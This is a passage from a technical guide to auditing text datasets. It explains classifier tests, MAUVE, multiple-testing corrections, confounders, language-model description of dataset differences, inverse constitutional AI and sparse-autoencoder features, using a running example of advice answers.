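Auditors using matched answers should keep both answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier may learn to associate a question about beekeeping, for example, with the label "old", and then mislabel the new answer. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the texts that the classifier labelled most confidently, and the features it relied on, after the test.

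### MAUVE

MAUVE measures how closely one collection of texts matches another. Researchers developed it to compare model-written text with human text. A model can err by producing texts that people would hardly ever write, or by failing to produce texts that people do write. MAUVE combines both errors into one number (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*).

Their recommended method embeds the texts from both datasets, clusters them together, and calculates each cluster's share of each dataset. Call the two sets of shares P and Q. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q lies between them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly R fits P:

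KL(P‖R) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Each λ gives one point on a graph,

(exp(−c × KL(P‖R)), exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)))

where c is a scaling factor. MAUVE is the area under the curve that these points trace as λ goes from 0 to 1, after adding the end points (1, 0) and (0, 1). It equals 1 when P and Q are identical.

The scaling factor, c, has a large effect on the MAUVE score. Two datasets with no clusters in common would score 0.004 with c = 5 but 0.5 with c = 1. *EPSVec* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, reports that an earlier study used c = 0.9, which would give two such datasets a score of 0.55. The paper also reports that its own synthetic data would get a nearly perfect score at that setting, and that the score dropped substantially as c increased.

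MAUVE scores also depend on the number of texts and clusters. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL* that MAUVE had not settled even after 5,000 texts with the standard setting of one cluster for every ten texts. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) notes that absolute values vary with the implementation while the ranking of datasets is robust. It lists every setting it used, including 1,000 texts per set, 100 clusters and a scaling factor of 5. Auditors should also list every setting, and should score two random halves of the reference as a baseline, using the same number of texts as in the main comparison. Shuffling the labels, as for MMD, gives a p-value.

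Even with c = 5, two datasets can get a high MAUVE score when one clearly leans toward a particular answer and the other doesn't. Suppose the career answers happened to be clustered into those that recommend the secure job and those that don't. If the shares were 70% and 30% in one dataset and 50% each in the other, MAUVE would be about 0.975.

The embedding can hide differences too. MAUVE often represents a text by a model's activations at the text's last word. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced random words near the beginning of texts and found that MAUVE didn't detect the change. This matters for an audit of flattery, since phrases like "What a great question!" usually come at the start of a response. Their alternative, SOL, compares activations at every position and detected the replacements.

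### How easily classifiers recognise a source

Classifiers have become very good at identifying a text's source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. After training on 10,000 answers from each model, a classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. For code, *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 95.4% among five models.

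Web text is harder to identify, but a classifier can still often tell which dataset it came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are collections of web pages for pretraining, all filtered in similar ways from the same public archive. Mansour and Heckel's classifier identified the correct dataset for 74.8% of texts, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 87% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who studied examples from both were right 63% of the time.

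Both teams removed or altered parts of the texts to find out which cues the classifiers used.

| What the classifier received | Five chat models (chance 20%) | C4 or FineWeb (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.4% |
| Text without special characters or formatting | 95.1% | 72.4% |
| Word counts only (with word pairs, for the chat models) | 85.5% | 63.5% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | not tested |
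| Text paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 66.0–83.2% |

For the chat models, word choice was a strong cue. Accuracy was still 88.9% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words in each answer. Characteristic phrases included "certainly" and "such as" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The answers also differed in content, since a classifier still identified the source of 58.1% of them after another model had summarised each in a paragraph. For the web collections, formatting mattered more. Accuracy in the paraphrasing test was lowest when the instructions for the paraphrasing model also ruled out line breaks and lists.

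Closely related sources are harder to separate. Among four sizes of the same Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Answers that one Llama model produced under different sampling settings were almost indistinguishable, with accuracy of 50–60% for each pair of settings. However, the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that even models trained on identical data can develop recognisable styles, because training involves randomness.

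### When every difference is significant

If a new model wrote the company's new answers, a classifier will almost certainly separate them from the old ones. The p-value will be close to zero whether or not the advice has changed, so reviewers can't use it to judge whether the new dataset is worse.

The same problem affects single rates once a dataset is large enough. Suppose 31% of the candidate's answers hedge, compared with 30% of the reference's. With 2,000 answers from each, this one-point difference is 0.7 standard errors and isn't significant. With 20,000 from each it is 2.2 standard errors (p = 0.03), and with a million it is more than 15. The difference is equally unimportant in all three cases. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and report the size of each difference with its confidence interval.

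*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds the tolerance into the test. Its null hypothesis is that the distance between the datasets is at most ε, rather than exactly zero. The value of ε can come from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable, such as two earlier versions that the company shipped without complaints. The test then checks whether the new version differs from the last one by more than ε.

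Shuffling labels doesn't work for this test because the datasets may already differ under the new null hypothesis, so their texts aren't interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues calculate the threshold from theory instead. They also found that pairs of datasets with the same MMD can differ in how easy they are to tell apart. Their version divides MMD² by a quantity that shrinks as the texts within each dataset become more alike, so the same MMD produces a larger result for two uniform datasets than for two varied ones. If the result isn't significant, the auditor has no evidence that the difference exceeds the tolerance, but a small sample could give the same result for datasets that are far apart.

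The company can't learn what to fix from a distance alone, however well calibrated it is. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue in *What is different between these datasets?* that people need to understand how the data changed, not only whether it did, to act on the change. If a classifier can tell two datasets apart with 99% accuracy because of bullet points, the company may not need to act, but 51% accuracy due to career advice may be a reason to reject a dataset.

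### Testing many attributes

Auditors who want to know how two datasets differ usually test many attributes. Even if the datasets don't differ, 200 tests at the 5% level will produce about 10 false alarms. Splitting the data into 400 topic clusters and testing all 200 attributes in each means 80,000 tests and about 4,000 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 attributes, each p-value has to be below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it misses many real differences of moderate size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the correction raises the z-score cut-off from 1.96 to about 4.9, which the word "steady" would still pass easily.

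The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds more real differences but allows a few false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k × 0.05 / 200. The last p-value at or below its limit marks the cutoff, and the auditor reports every attribute up to and including that one. If the 30th p-value is 0.006, it passes, because its limit is 30 × 0.05 / 200 = 0.0075. If no later one passes, the auditor reports 30 differences and should expect one or two to be false. The expected share of false findings stays at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related. Positive relationships are common, and "hedges" and "avoids a recommendation" probably have one.

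Holding out half of the data provides a further check, which is essential when the auditor found an attribute by reading the texts. The auditor explores one half freely, writes down which attributes seem to differ and in which direction, and tests only those on the other half. A false alarm from the first half has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction at the 5% level, so 10 false alarms would produce an average of one repeat every four audits. If the auditor tests 12 attributes on the second half, a Bonferroni limit of 0.05 / 12 = 0.004 is enough to keep the chance of any false alarm there to at most 5%.

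The held-out half also gives a fairer estimate of each difference. The largest gaps in the first half are partly due to chance, so the same gaps tend to be smaller in the second. But holding out data doesn't correct for a judge that labels politeness as doubt, or for a difference in the mix of questions, because these problems appear in both halves.

### Length, format and prompt mix

A real difference between datasets can still have an uninteresting cause, such as a difference in answer length. Suppose every sentence in both datasets has a 3% chance of containing a hedge, but the old answers have 10 sentences and the new ones 15. Then 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% of the old answers and 1 − 0.97¹⁵ = 37% of the new ones contain at least one hedge. Length is a confounder because it differs between the datasets and also affects the attribute. The auditor can compare answers of similar length or count hedges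 per 1,000 words.

Format can dominate a classifier test in the same way. To check for this, the auditor can train a second classifier only on each answer's length and its numbers of headings, bullet points and bold phrases. If this classifier reaches 55% accuracy and the full classifier reaches 56%, the full classifier may have learned little beyond format. The auditor can then strip the formatting, cut the answers to the same length and repeat the test. Some of the difference will usually remain. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text reduced it to 91.4%.

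Differences in the prompts are the most misleading because they change what the answers are about. In the earlier example with unmatched questions, people with children to support asked three quarters of the questions in one dataset and one quarter in the other. If the answers mention the children, a classifier could tell the datasets apart with 75% accuracy even if the advice were the same. Matched prompts rule this out. Without matched prompts, the auditor can run the same tests on the prompts themselves. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that such measures work for any two collections of text. If the prompts differ, the auditor should compare answers within each type of prompt, or weight the types equally in both datasets.

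Adjusting for a confounder can also remove part of the difference the auditor wants to measure. If the new answers are longer because they add three sentences of caution to every recommendation, comparing only answers of equal length will discard many of the most cautious ones. In that case the auditor should report the difference with and without the adjustment, and read some of the longer answers to see what the extra sentences contain.

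## How can a language model describe the difference between two datasets?

After training a classifier to separate two versions of a dataset, an auditor still has to work out what the classifier relied on. Ranked words such as "steady" offer clues but don't explain the difference. A language model can read texts from both versions and propose an explanation as a plain statement, such as "advises seeing a professional". A judge then measures how often the statement is true of the texts in each version, as it would for any other attribute. This lets auditors measure differences they hadn't thought to look for.

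### Proposing statements and checking them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, defined the task as a search. Given two collections of texts, the aim is to find a statement that is true more often of texts in one than in the other. They scored each statement on random pairs, with one text from each collection. The score is the share of pairs in which the statement fits the text from the first collection better. If every text either has the attribute or lacks it, and pairs where both or neither have it count as half, then

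score = ½ + ½ × (rate in the first collection − rate in the second)

This score therefore ranks statements in the same order as the difference between the two rates. Suppose 41% of the company's new answers advise seeing a professional, compared with 22% of the old ones. The difference is 19 percentage points and the score is 0.595. A score of 0.5 would mean that the statement doesn't separate the versions.

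Nobody can score every possible statement, so Zhong and colleagues had one model propose a few dozen statements and another check them. The proposer, GPT-3, could read only a little text at once, so each prompt held just five texts from each collection. Five random texts may not show the difference, because two collections usually overlap. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict which collection each text came from. They filled some prompts with texts from the 5% or 20% that it classified most confidently, and others with random texts.

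Each prompt ended with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. The researchers stopped each completion at the first comma or full stop and blocked words such as "group", so that each statement made a single claim that a checker could test on individual texts. Without these limits, a typical completion would have been "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes two claims, one of them about a whole group. Thirty prompts with two completions each gave 60 statements.

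The checker was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. For each statement, it read 400 random pairs of texts, in both orders, and answered whether the statement was truer of one text than of the other. The system then reported the five statements with the highest scores.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. They counted a success if any of the five statements meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human description. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded in 7% of cases without special training or the checker, and in 31% with the checker. Training it on 302 example statements raised the success rate to 61%, and a 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%.

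Those models are long out of date, but two of their findings show what this kind of audit can catch. Researchers had used one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them. In a dataset of spam text messages, the system reported that the spam contained more hyperlinks than the other messages. Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on that dataset and gave it ten of their own messages about research, all with links. It labelled all ten as spam, but when the links were removed, it labelled none of them as spam.

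### Adding a goal

The largest difference between two datasets is often one the auditor doesn't care about, such as the number of bullet points. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and names this task D5. It also splits each dataset in half. Models propose and check statements about the differences on one half, and people validate a selection of them on the other.

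The main measure is validity:

validity = (average certainty that the statement is true of texts in the first dataset) − (the same average for the second)

Three crowd workers rate how certain they are that the description is true of each text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every rating were 0 or 1, validity would equal the difference between the shares of texts in the two datasets that fit the description.

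A statement can be valid and still useless. If the goal is to compare the writing style of high-scoring and low-scoring essays, "achieves higher scores" is perfectly valid but doesn't describe style. Raters therefore also score relevance from 0 to 2. For this goal, "argues for abortion" would get 0, "uses the word 'I'" would get 1, and "writes in first person" would get 2. Two further ratings cover novelty (how hard the finding would be to come up with) and significance (how useful it would be to know). All three ratings are subjective, and raters agreed only moderately on relevance, with a kappa of 0.56. Including the goal in the prompt still raised the share of proposed statements with the top relevance rating from 52% to 79% on 100 real problems.

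Zhong and colleagues tested whether the system could recover a known difference by generating 300 pairs of datasets that differed in two ways. For example, one dataset might be all in English and mostly about sports, and the other all in French and mostly about art. If the goal was to compare topics, only the topic difference counted as correct, although the language difference was often larger.

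| Proposer | Goal and checker | Checker only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3 model) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The best result, 27%, isn't comparable with the 76% from 2022, because the system had only one attempt instead of five and had to avoid a plausible wrong answer. When the system picked a proposal at random instead of using the checker's ranking, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 8%. Most of its proposals were therefore wrong, and much of the accuracy came from the ranking.

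### The company's advice answers

An auditor can run the same procedure on the two versions of the advice dataset. The auditor splits the questions into two halves, keeping both answers to each question together. A model reads batches of answers from the first half, with the goal of finding changes in the advice itself rather than in its length or layout. A judge checks each proposed statement on other answers from that half. The auditor then takes the best few statements to the second half, where the judge labels 1,000 random answers from each version. The results might look like this:

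| Statement | New answers | Old answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a professional | 41% | 22% | 19 points |
| Urges caution | 53% | 38% | 15 points |
| Gives a balanced view | 64% | 61% | 3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from about 15 to 23 points, before any correction for testing several statements. The third difference could easily be due to chance.

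A 19-point difference isn't necessarily a fault. Advice to see a doctor is welcome in an answer about chest pain, but it may avoid the question when the user asks about a noisy neighbour. The auditor should calculate the two rates for each topic and read some of the answers where only the new version refers the user to a professional.

### Fitting several statements at once

The second statement in the table may add nothing to the first. Suppose the judge counts every referral to a professional as urging caution, and 20% of the remaining answers urge caution in both versions. The overall rates are then 41% + 0.2 × 59% = 53% and 22% + 0.2 × 78% = 38%, and the whole 15-point difference comes from the referrals.

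A logistic regression can reveal this. It predicts which version an answer came from, using the judge's labels as ones and zeros:

log(odds that the answer is new) = b + w₁ × (advises seeing a professional) + w₂ × (urges caution)

In this example w₁ is 0.90 and w₂ is 0. A referral multiplies the odds that an answer is new by e^0.90, or about 2.5, and a call for caution without a referral doesn't change them.

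Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, wrote a program that searches for the statements as well as the weights. It works for several kinds of statistical model. In classification, the program finds statements that separate labelled groups, as in the regression above. In clustering, a statement such as "discusses the U.S. Election" defines each cluster, and texts that fit no statement go into a background cluster. For texts collected over time, the statements stay fixed while their weights drift, which shows what is becoming more common. The clustering and time models use the same formula for the probability of a text x:

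p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

Here φ₁(x) is 1 if the first statement is true of x and 0 if it isn't. A large positive weight makes texts that satisfy the statement much more probable.

The program can't improve a statement in small numerical steps, so it starts by replacing each statement with a direction in the embedding space. It adjusts each direction until it fits the data, then sorts a sample of texts by how closely their embeddings align with it. A language model reads the sorted sample and proposes statements that would explain the order, and the program chooses the one that fits best. The program then finds the least useful statement in the set, replaces it in the same way, and repeats this several times.

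On five collections with known topics, Zhong and colleagues matched the program's statements with the true ones and calculated F1, a score that falls when texts are missed or wrongly included and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.64, compared with 0.27 for showing a model some of the texts and asking for statements. Some statements were still too broad. In a collection of encyclopedia entries, the closest match for both "plant" and "animal" was "a specific species of plant or animal", and the closest match for "artist" was "music", with an F1 of 0.37.

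The method is also slow, because a model has to check every candidate statement against every text. For the company, checking 60 statements on all 40,000 answers would take 2.4 million judgements. A random sample of 1,000 answers from each version would reduce this to 120,000.

### Recovering the rules behind preference data

An auditor of preference data wants to know what distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements and searches for a list of principles that would reproduce them.

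Their method gives a model one pair of responses at a time, along with the label, and has it propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many pairs produce nearly identical principles, so the program clusters their embeddings and keeps one principle from each cluster. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and either votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles relevant to less than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

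The researchers validate the final list of principles by having a model use it to label pairs not used in the search, then counting how often the model reproduces the original choices. This test works poorly when the model would make the same choices without the list. On a set of general human preferences, GPT-4o did no better with the principles than without them. After Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs.

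They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. In PRISM, a collection of preferences from people around the world, a principle favouring numbered lists predicted the choice in 72% of the pairs to which it applied, while one favouring "overly lengthy" responses predicted only 58%. But the length principle applied to 97% of pairs and the list principle to 18%. Correct predictions minus incorrect ones came to about 15% of all pairs for length and 8% for lists, so length is the broader bias. Neutrality had opposite effects in two datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of the choices to which it applied in PRISM, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes from the public.

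Findeis and colleagues caution that these principles only correlate with the choices. People who preferred the longer response may not have wanted it to be "overly lengthy", and several quite different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well.

A list of principles also leaves conflicts unresolved, for example when one principle favours the shorter response and another the more detailed one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) compared two ways of applying the same list. In one, a model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The first reproduced 64.5% of the original choices and the second 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. When a model reads the list, some of its accuracy may come from its own sense of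 which response is better, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the list explains the data.

Clifford and colleagues then dropped weak principles early, showed a model pairs where mediocre ones failed, and had it rewrite them. Majority voting on the improved lists reproduced 64.6% of choices, compared with 65.5% for the model, and the two methods agreed on 78% of pairs. Majority voting is now the better choice for an audit because an auditor can count the votes by hand.

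### How far newer models have removed the faults

The 2022 system's most basic fault was that its proposer read too few texts. If a proposer reads five random answers from each version of the advice data, the new answers will contain more referrals to a professional than the old ones only 63% of the time, even though the true difference is 19 points. The lean toward secure jobs is much harder to spot. Few answers concern careers, so in more than half of such samples, none of the ten answers would recommend the secure job.

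Current models can read thousands of texts in one prompt, but they can't necessarily count what is in them. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark that requires models to analyse many texts one by one and add up the results, found that leading models of the time struggled even at moderate lengths. The order of the texts can also matter. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted a few unusual combinations in 1,000 texts, such as Croatian with many emojis, and found that a model detected them when the texts were in some orders but not others.

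Having the model read the texts in matched pairs is more reliable. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts, but the method works equally well for two versions of a dataset. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two responses. A program then clusters similar differences, and a model summarises each cluster as a statement. Jiang and colleagues had found the SAE-based method better and cheaper than earlier pipelines of this kind, but this improved pipeline performed about as well overall as the SAE-based method.

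Kempf and colleagues report two numbers for each statement, measured on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts where one response shows the behaviour more than the other, and accuracy is the share of those in which it is the predicted one. For yes-or-no attributes, the two combine into the familiar difference:

difference between the rates = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Suppose that for 25% of questions only the new answer advises seeing a professional, and for 6% only the old one does. The frequency is 31%, the accuracy is 25/31 = 81%, and the difference is again 19 points. Reporting both frequency and accuracy distinguishes a rare but consistent change from a common one that goes in each direction almost equally often.

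One model in the study had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The pipeline detected that this model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A proposer that read five random responses would have missed this behavior about 84% of the time. The pipeline also detected that the model's responses had become shorter, averaging 68 word fragments compared with 496.

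Choosing the texts more cleverly may not help. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) had AI agents search a large collection of Slovak web pages for groups of defective texts, and checked the proposed groups with labels from judges who didn't know which method had proposed each one. When each method could inspect 300 documents, the best simple baseline found more confirmed groups than an agent did in a single run. One defect was a content farm that supplied 5.3% of the collection. About 16 of 300 random documents would come from it, and three of the baselines found it.

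Proposers also tend to return to the most obvious differences. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles whose many valid solutions were all known. As the number of solutions grew, the models still proposed valid ones but repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total. The puzzles didn't involve text datasets, but an auditor who asks for 60 differences should expect a similar problem. The 2023 system, for instance, sometimes reported the same finding twice in slightly different words, such as two statements about rude staff in customer reviews. Searching one topic at a time should help, as it does when a classifier looks for the lean toward secure jobs.

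Vague statements are harder to remove automatically. "Produces better responses", for example, gives a developer nothing to act on, but a statement that one punctuation mark is used more often is too narrow to be of much use. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how abstract each statement was, from 1 to 5, but they consider the ratings useful only for comparing statements with one another.

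The result also depends on how the checker interprets a statement. For example, one checker might count a union representative as a professional and another might not. In five findings that Zhong and colleagues described in detail in 2023, the checker found a difference 1.4 to 3 times as large as people did. Between reviews of an airline and its low-cost subsidiary, the difference for "mentions lack of legroom" was 38 points according to the checker and 16 according to people. Newer checkers can be accurate when the statement is concrete. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the checker found a difference in the use of tables in 11.4% of response pairs, and a simple pattern search showed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

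For less concrete statements, the choice of judge still matters. Clifford and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, apply the same principles to the same pairs of responses. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they favoured the same response about 73% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed only about 81% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement but not all. Rewriting the principles hardly changed the agreement between models. The strongest current models may agree more often, but the study didn't include them.

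Auditors should have judges from different model families check each important statement, and have people label a sample. *VibeCheck* (2024), a system for describing how two models' responses differ, tests on held-out prompts whether judges agree on its statements, whether the statements identify which model wrote a response, and whether they predict which response people prefer. If judges can't agree on a statement, auditors should reword it and add examples of borderline cases before relying on its rates.

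Even accurate statements may cover only a small part of how texts differ. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a model to propose verbal descriptions of dimensions along which people might prefer one option to another. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, 10 to 15 dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options' embeddings, but for language models' responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6%. Some of the remaining variation is surely unimportant, since much of the variation between random pairs of responses comes from their topics. An auditor can estimate what the statements miss by comparing a classifier that reads the full answers with one that receives only the judge's labels for the statements. If the first correctly identifies which dataset 90% of held-out answers came from and the second only 62%, the statements leave out most of what separates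 the two datasets.

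## How can learned text features reveal differences between datasets?

A language model that proposes differences between two datasets tends to repeat the obvious ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead converts each text into a list of tens of thousands of attributes, nearly all absent from that text. An auditor can then find candidate differences by counting every attribute in both datasets, without having thought of any of the attributes beforehand.

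### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation. A single number in that list rarely stands for anything people could name. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the model uses only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to find these directions.

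Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one value for each feature. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training sets the numbers in W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂, and the function f turns most feature values into zeros. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation is a constant plus a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The standard training method minimises

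‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the largest feature values. One of them, BatchTopK, fixes the average number kept per text or token.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. The penalty is lower for the third direction alone, because its value is 2 while the other two values add up to 2.8. If (0.6, 0.8) is the model's direction for doctors, the SAE has a single feature for doctors.

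The features have no labels after training. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang and colleagues label them in the usual way, by showing a language model ten texts that activate a feature and ten that don't, then asking what the first ten have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the label. To describe a whole text, they take each feature's highest value across the text's tokens.

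The model that supplies the activations only processes the texts, so it doesn't have to be the model that wrote them or the one that will be trained on them. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for every dataset. The company Goodfire had already trained an SAE with 65,536 features on that model's activations from chatbot conversations.

SAE features can capture behavior in a text, such as repetition, as well as its topic. When Jiang and colleagues searched for responses in which a model was stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned texts about memory and repetition, while SAE features returned texts that repeated themselves. An auditor looking for flattery or hedging also needs to search by behavior, because flattering answers rarely discuss flattery.

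### Counting features in two datasets

For each feature, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of texts in each dataset that activate it on at least one token, then subtract one share from the other. They keep features whose shares differ by more than 3 percentage points, up to the 200 with the largest differences. A model writes new labels for these features from the texts being compared, because the ready-made labels may not fit. It then merges overlapping features into at most ten statements and leaves out features whose labels don't match the tokens that activated them. A judge then checks each statement on every text, as in the propose-and-check methods.

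A statement counts as verified if the judge's rates differ by more than one point. This is a low bar, because chance alone can easily produce a one-point difference in samples of 1,000 responses. Response length can also distort the feature counts, since a longer response has more tokens that could activate a feature.

To test the method on known differences, Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres, and chatbot responses with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same meaning. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5 both datasets and asked for the main difference in one sentence, its answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. If two datasets have one dominant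 difference, asking a good model may be enough to find it.

The SAE did better when the differences were less obvious. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's responses to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models, and measured each difference against whichever of the nine came closest to Grok-4. The SAE led to four verified statements, with differences of 19 to 46 points. In one baseline, a language model listed the differences prompt by prompt and a program clustered them. This baseline also found the largest difference, Grok-4's tendency to end with an offer of further help, but its other four verified statements had differences of only 3 to 18 points.

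Grok-4 also asked for more context or details 46 points more often than GPT-5, the closest of the other models. In one prompt, the user described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket in the riddle, answered several possible readings and invited the user to clarify.

The SAE method also processed fewer tokens, as these totals in millions show:

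| Comparison | SAE | Model lists differences, then summarises them | Model lists differences, program clusters them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Responses with and without a note about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

Most of the token savings come from reusing features, since the reader processes each text once and the auditor can use that text's features in every later comparison. With only two datasets, as in the company's case, the SAE method used about half as many tokens as the baselines. Its statements covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the distinctive responses than the baselines' statements did. Kempf and colleagues' improved pipeline, which needs no SAE, is therefore a reasonable alternative for a single comparison.

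### Features that occur together

SAE features can also reveal unexpected links between prompts and responses within one dataset. Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two features occur together than chance would predict:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of examples with each feature, and p(i, j) is the share with both. If two features each occur in 5% of examples, they would occur together in 0.25% by chance. If they occur together in 4%, the NPMI is 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. Many pairs with a high NPMI are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

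In 10,000 examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts occurred with features for "hope" in the responses. This was because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct," which was part of a format the developers had given the model that wrote the data. The language-model baseline did not find this link. Tülu 3 learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some coding questions, especially those with several parts and a named character.

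### Why one response won

With preference data, an auditor can compare two responses to the same prompt and test which differences predict the preferred response. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A and train an SAE on these differences. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair, because two such responses differ in far fewer ways than texts in general do.

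A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the property and negative when response B does. An SAE without negative values tends to learn the same property twice, once for each response (Movva, Milli et al., 2025, first version).

A language model labels each feature from five pairs with high values. A judge then applies the label to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the judge's answers don't correlate significantly with its values. For each remaining feature z, they fit a logistic regression:

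probability that A wins = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in word count)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Including word count prevents a feature from appearing to predict wins merely because longer responses tend to win.

The features are informative even before anyone has labelled which response they prefer, because annotators can't express a preference between responses that don't differ. If both responses to every career question recommended the secure job, no labels could correct that bias. In PRISM, which collected responses from 21 models, the features mostly concerned tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four responses meant to reflect diverse values, the features concerned content, such as practical steps or the environment.

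Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the effects they found, as changes in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the property and the other response doesn't:

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
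| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |
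| Reddit (votes on comments) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |

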